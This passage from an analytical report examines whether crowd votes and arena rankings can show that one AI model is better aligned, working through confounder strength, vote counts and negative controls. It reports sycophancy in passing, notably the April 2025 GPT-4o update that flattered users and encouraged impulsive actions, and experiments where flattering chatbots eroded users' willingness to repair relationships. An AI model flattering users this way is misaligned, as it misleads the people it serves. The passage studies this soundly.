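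HUMAINE also provides the strongest evidence for trusting crowds. For every win by a less effective answer that was longer or more flattering, there were 2.5 wins by a more effective answer with no advantage in length or flattery. Length didn't help in HUMAINE, although longer answers and bold text did better on Compar:IA. However, most contests fell into neither group, and effectiveness isn't the same as honesty, since an answer can seem to achieve the user's goal while being false. Answers that expressed an appropriate degree of uncertainty were slightly less likely to win (odds ratio 0.91). Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, scored well for helpfulness, completeness and trustworthiness but ranked in the bottom half on preference.

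These studies compare answers that may differ in many other ways. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, instead assigned sycophancy at random. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either readily endorsed their actions or did not. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and trusted it more. A second experiment, using invented conflicts in which most people had judged the user to be wrong, gave similar results. The version published in *Science* in 2026 covers three experiments with 2,405 people.

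The evidence that people rated worse advice higher is stronger for the invented conflicts than for the real ones, where nobody knew who was at fault and some participants may have had good reason not to apologise. Participants also rated one chatbot instead of choosing between two, but the size of the effect still helps show how a comparison could be reversed. Sycophancy raised ratings in the live conversations by 0.46 points on a seven-point scale. Suppose B's advice deserves a rating 0.3 points higher than A's, and A is as sycophantic as the chatbot in the experiment. If flattery raises the rating but not the quality of the advice, A would be rated 0.16 points higher than B.

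### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

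Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new version. Such tests measure thumbs-up rates, choices between paired answers and patterns of use. The Decoder reports that the update won its test because users came back more often. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy. It gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

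The A/B test may have been a fair measure of what its users liked at the time. OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". But the episode doesn't clearly show that people preferred a badly aligned model, because many users complained once the update reached everyone. The test group may have been unrepresentative, or people may have tired of flattery after a few days. In its account, OpenAI gives no figures for the test and says that several changes may have contributed. The episode is good evidence that favourable user tests can miss sycophancy, but it can't show how often they do.

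### Errors in expert judgement

Experts also disagree about which answer is better, which limits the obvious remedy of letting them decide. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used shared instructions to rate 360 AI answers about mental health on eight factors. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a bad answer could do the most damage.

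Much of this disagreement was systematic. The psychiatrists' average ratings on a single factor differed by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, one psychiatrist emphasised safety, another emphasised keeping the person engaged, and the third emphasised the person's culture. A model that quickly refers people to emergency services might therefore be better aligned by one psychiatrist's standard and worse by another's.

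Averaging ratings from more experts reduces the effect of random disagreement. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), a study of simulated counselling, a single expert's reliability was between 0.20 and 0.26 on four of five scales. The panel average's reliability on those scales was between 0.79 and 0.84, though the study treats these figures as rough because different experts rated different transcripts. On the fifth scale, even the average reached only 0.30. A reliable average doesn't show which view of good care is right, and Jafari and colleagues object that averaging can produce a compromise that no expert would defend.

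Expert judgements are still useful for estimating a and b. If experts assess a random sample of 1,000 comparisons that people voted on and find that A was better in 45%, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference from 50%. With the error rates in the worked example, even an unlimited number of ordinary votes would reduce the number of expert judgements needed for the same precision by only about a quarter. If the experts have different standards, an analyst can repeat the calculation for each standard and report which ones put A ahead.

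## How strong a hidden factor published claims can withstand

A published ranking gives scores rather than votes, but the gap between two scores is enough to calculate how strong a hidden factor would have to be to produce it. With many votes, the Γ that removes a lead equals the winner's odds, so on the chess scale a gap of D rating points corresponds to

$$\Gamma = 10^{D/400}$$

The table applies this to gaps of different sizes. Its last column concerns chance rather than bias.

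| Gap in points | Win rate | Γ that removes the lead | Decisive votes needed to detect the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50.4% | 1.02 | 141,000 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 1.06 | 12,700 |
| 35 | 55.0% | 1.22 | 1,040 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 1.78 | 134 |
| 300 | 84.9% | 5.62 | 22 |

### How many votes a small lead needs

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the formula behind the last column. If δ is the distance between the true win rate and 50%, a study has a 90% chance of detecting the lead, at the usual 5% significance level, with about

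$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

decisive judgements. Halving a lead therefore quadruples the votes needed. A win rate of 56% takes about 731.

Lee examined 34 pairs of models on Chatbot Arena that had at least 200 decisive votes each. In six of them (17.6%), the win rate was within 10 percentage points of 50%, and a typical pair among those six needed about 506 judgements to tell apart. The median margin across all 34 pairs was 32 points, which takes only 26 judgements to detect. Lee attributes the large margins to selection, since pairs with a clear winner tended to attract more votes. Six pairs are too few to show how common close comparisons are, and models next to each other at the top of a ranking are usually even closer.

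Ties increase the number of comparisons a study needs. In HUMAINE, Petrova and colleagues found that people called a tie in only 10% of comparisons when naming an overall winner, but in 65% when judging trust, ethics and safety, which is closer to what most people mean by alignment. At those rates, collecting 1,040 decisive votes would take about 1,160 comparisons for the overall winner and 2,970 for trust, ethics and safety.

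Lee advises researchers to estimate the margin from a pilot of 30 to 100 votes before deciding how many to collect. A pilot of that size can identify a large margin but can't measure a small one. In Lee's example, a pilot of 50 votes gives a win rate of 56%, which leads to the figure of 731 votes. But the standard error with 50 votes is 7 points, so the true rate could easily be 50%, in which case there is no lead to detect, or 63%, which would take only about 156 votes. This doesn't affect Lee's main conclusion that a study finding no significant difference may have had too few votes, and so hasn't shown that the models are equal.

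### Measured effects as yardsticks

These values of Γ can be compared with the estimates in Compar:IA by Zilinskas and colleagues. In their analysis of formatting alone, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 1.19 times the odds of winning, or about 30 rating points. The full adjustment lowered this to 18 points and gave 27 points for varied vocabulary and 14 for length.

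These figures apply to two models only if their answers differ by a full standard deviation on average. If A's answers have a tenth of a standard deviation more bold text than B's, the larger estimate implies a 3-point advantage for A. Bold text could explain a 100-point lead only if the models differed by more than three standard deviations.

The yardsticks are also associations, not measured biases, and French volunteers may respond to bold text differently from other people.

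How often an influence occurs matters too. On Compar:IA, instantly replaying one answer gave the other an advantage of about 220 rating points, but if only 5% of the battles between two models involve such a replay, always of the same model's answer, the effect on their overall comparison is about 10 points. Other findings can't be converted to rating points. HUMAINE found that age moved a model by 2.8 places on average, but one place may equal less than a point where scores are close together and 20 points elsewhere.

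### Two neighbours at the top of a ranking

Arena and OpenAI published the scores and win rates behind the next three claims, but the values of Γ and the other confounder strengths are illustrative calculations.

In late 2026, two Google models led a version of Arena's text ranking that used only decisive votes. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 1,550 ± 13 and Gemini 4 Argon scored 1,547 ± 7. If these are independent 95% margins of error, the 3-point gap has a margin of about 15 points, so chance alone could explain it. The result was much the same in the version with ties, where the models scored 1,526 ± 10 and 1,522 ± 5.

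Arena counts two models as tied if their "rank spreads" overlap. A model's rank spread, published beside its score, runs from the best to the worst place consistent with all the models' intervals. Both Gemini models had a spread from first to third, so Arena counted them as tied.

Chance alone could explain this lead, without a hidden factor. Confirming a gap of exactly 3 points could take about 141,000 direct votes between the two models, while Carbon's score rested on 3,309 decisive votes against all its opponents. If further votes did confirm that gap, a hidden factor with a Γ of 1.02 would remove the lead. Premise 3, that the annotators and prompts represent the target population, would be most at risk, because switching between crowdworkers and experts typically moved a model by about 13 points in Jha's data.

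The break-even share, meaning the share of one voter group at which two models tie, is the appropriate test. In an invented example, half the voters are lay people, who choose Carbon over Argon 51.4% of the time, and half are experts, who choose Carbon 49.4% of the time. Carbon wins 50.4% of votes overall, but Argon would lead in any population with less than 30% lay people. Here, a difference of 2 percentage points between the groups is enough to make the result depend on who votes.

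### A gap between generations

In the ranking by decisive votes, Carbon was 348 points ahead of the first version of GPT-4, from March 2023, which had 1,202 points. That gap implies a win rate of 88% and a Γ of 7.4. Counting a tie as half a win for each model brings their scores closer, so the ranking that includes ties has a gap of only 238 points and a Γ of 3.9. The Γ of 7.4 is the right one here because Γ describes decisive votes.

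Neither chance nor any style effect measured so far can explain a gap this large. By the larger Compar:IA estimate, Carbon's answers would need over 11 standard deviations more bold text than GPT-4's to explain it.

Premise 1, that only the models differed systematically, could still be false, because few visitors can have compared these two models directly. Most of GPT-4's votes probably date from 2023 and 2024. The ranking connects GPT-4 to Carbon through models released in between, and a small bias can accumulate along such a chain. Suppose ten comparisons link the two models, and each gives the newer model an undeserved 35 points, perhaps because visitors recognise a new model's style and are curious about it. The ten biases would add up to the whole gap, although each would require a Γ of only 1.22.

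This is an extreme case. A real ranking combines many overlapping chains, some much shorter than ten links, and the bias would have to favour the newer model nearly every time. An arena could test this directly by showing both models' answers to current visitors. If Carbon wins 88% of the time, 200 decisive votes would measure its win rate to within about 5 percentage points. A result near 60% would show that much of the gap came from the chain.

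There is also some evidence that doesn't depend on votes, since Arena concluded from its Alignment Index that alignment had improved across generations.

### InstructGPT in 2022

OpenAI's InstructGPT results are an early example of an alignment claim based on preference data. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. Both models had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Annotators also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with only 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3's, although GPT-3 was more than 100 times larger.

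InstructGPT's win rate of 85% gives a Γ of 5.7, or about 300 rating points. When the researchers gave the older model, GPT-3, examples of the task in its prompt, InstructGPT's win rate fell to 71%, for which Γ is 2.4. The claim about the smaller model includes only a direction and no win rate, so its Γ can't be calculated. Γ would be 1.22 at a win rate of 55% and 1.86 at 65%.

Premise 4, that the preferred answer is the better-aligned one, is the most likely to fail here, and the test for differential error fits this case. If the two large models were equally well aligned, annotators must have recognised the better answer 70 percentage points more often when it came from InstructGPT than when it came from GPT-3, for example 95% of the time against 25%. That is hard to believe if "aligned" means helpful, because annotators can usually see which answer does what the prompt asked.

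The 85% preference for InstructGPT is much weaker evidence about harmlessness. OpenAI found that InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 when told to, so on those prompts it was more harmful because it followed instructions better. The 85% also came from about 40 contractors whom OpenAI had selected. If only a fifth of users judged as the contractors did, and the rest chose InstructGPT less than 41% of the time, users overall would prefer GPT-3.

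### Several weak biases together

A model's lead can survive each hidden factor an analyst considers separately and still be false, because several weak factors can act together. Suppose models A and B are equally good, and each of the following biases favours A. The numbers are invented, except for the measured effects of replays and bold text.

| Bias | A's win rate from this bias alone | Rating points |
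|---|---|---|
| The site replays stored answers from B in 5% of battles and never replays A's | 51.4% | 10 |
| 74% of people who prefer A vote, but only 70% of those who prefer B | 51.4% | 10 |
| Annotators recognise A's better answers 2.8 percentage points more often than B's | 51.4% | 10 |
| A uses half a standard deviation more bold text, and the claim concerns content alone | 51.3% | 9 |

Rating points add, at least approximately, so together these biases give A a lead of about 38 points, or a Γ of 1.25. That is enough to explain a published lead of 35 points, although each bias alone would explain less than a third of it.

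This is the worst case. If each bias were equally likely to favour either model, independently of the others, all four would favour A only one time in 16, and their typical combined effect would be about 19 points. But biases often share a cause. For example, people who recognise and like A may be both more willing to vote and more forgiving of its mistakes.

Collecting more votes narrows the confidence interval but doesn't reduce the biases. With 1,000 direct votes between evenly matched models, the 95% interval is about 22 points on either side. With 100,000 votes, it shrinks to about 2 points, but the biases still contribute 19 points.

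*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports simulated evaluations with AI judges in which intervals that ignored the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions contained the true value less often as the number of test items grew. On a real safety benchmark, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost, while a design costing 120 times as much reduced it by only 5% more. Human voters differ from AI judges, but by the same reasoning, collecting votes from several groups of annotators or through several interfaces should help more than collecting more votes from one group or interface.

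Lee calculates that if an influence shared by all votes gives any two of them a correlation of 0.001, no number of votes provides more information than 1,000 independent ones. Detecting a 55% win rate takes slightly more than 1,000 independent votes, so it would be impossible however many people voted.

### Negative controls

A negative control can show whether a bias exists, which sensitivity analysis can't do. It is a comparison whose true result the analyst already knows, usually a tie, so any other result is a sign of bias, including bias nobody suspected.

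An arena can run a model against itself by showing two of its answers under the labels A and B. Each side should win half the time. Arena has occasionally produced such battles by accident, when it briefly served one model through two connections at once, and in October 2025 it began filtering them out. Filtering makes sense for the ranking, because these battles contain no information about differences between models, but an analyst could keep them separately to check whether votes on the site split evenly when they should.

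Singh and colleagues deliberately submitted the same model twice, which serves as a negative control, and got scores 17 points apart. Their margins of error were so wide that a bias of less than about 30 points could have gone unnoticed. A negative control needs as many votes as it takes to establish the lead it is meant to check, so detecting a 10-point bias takes about 12,700 decisive votes.

A control also detects only biases that can affect its two sides differently. Running a model against itself would reveal the left-side advantage Arena found in battles inserted into ongoing chats. It would not reveal the advantage for the organisation whose model wrote the earlier turns, because both answers would come from the same organisation.

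Showing voters two identical answers is a stricter control because it also removes chance differences between answers from the same model. Any consistent preference must then come from the presentation. Compar:IA's caching experiment came close to this by delivering the same stored texts in two ways. A site can't use many identical pairs, because visitors who notice them may take their other votes less seriously.

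An analyst can detect hidden changes over time with a reference pair, two frozen models that the site keeps comparing. Chen and colleagues similarly propose using frozen models to measure drift. Suppose one model in the pair beats the other in 60% of 10,000 votes in March and 64% of 10,000 in September. Neither model has changed, so the voters, the prompts or the site must have changed, and the shift equals about 30 rating points. A third model that gained 20 points over the same months may not have improved.

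Passing these controls supports only premise 1.

### A reporting template

A short statement with five entries would let readers judge how much to trust a comparison. The table lists these entries for the two claims from Arena's ranking.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon ahead of Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Carbon ahead of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | People who use Arena in late 2026, and their prompts | The same, although many of GPT-4's votes probably came from earlier visitors |
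| What Arena randomised | Which models answered each prompt | The same, but few battles can have included both models |
| Strength required | None, because chance could explain the lead; a Γ of 1.02 if the gap were exact | A Γ of 7.4 in direct votes, or 1.22 at each link in a chain of ten |
| Yardstick | About 13 points for switching between crowdworkers and experts | About 30 points for one standard deviation more bold text |
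| What the public data don't record | Voters' age, profession and reasons for asking | The same, and how GPT-4's early voters would have judged Carbon |
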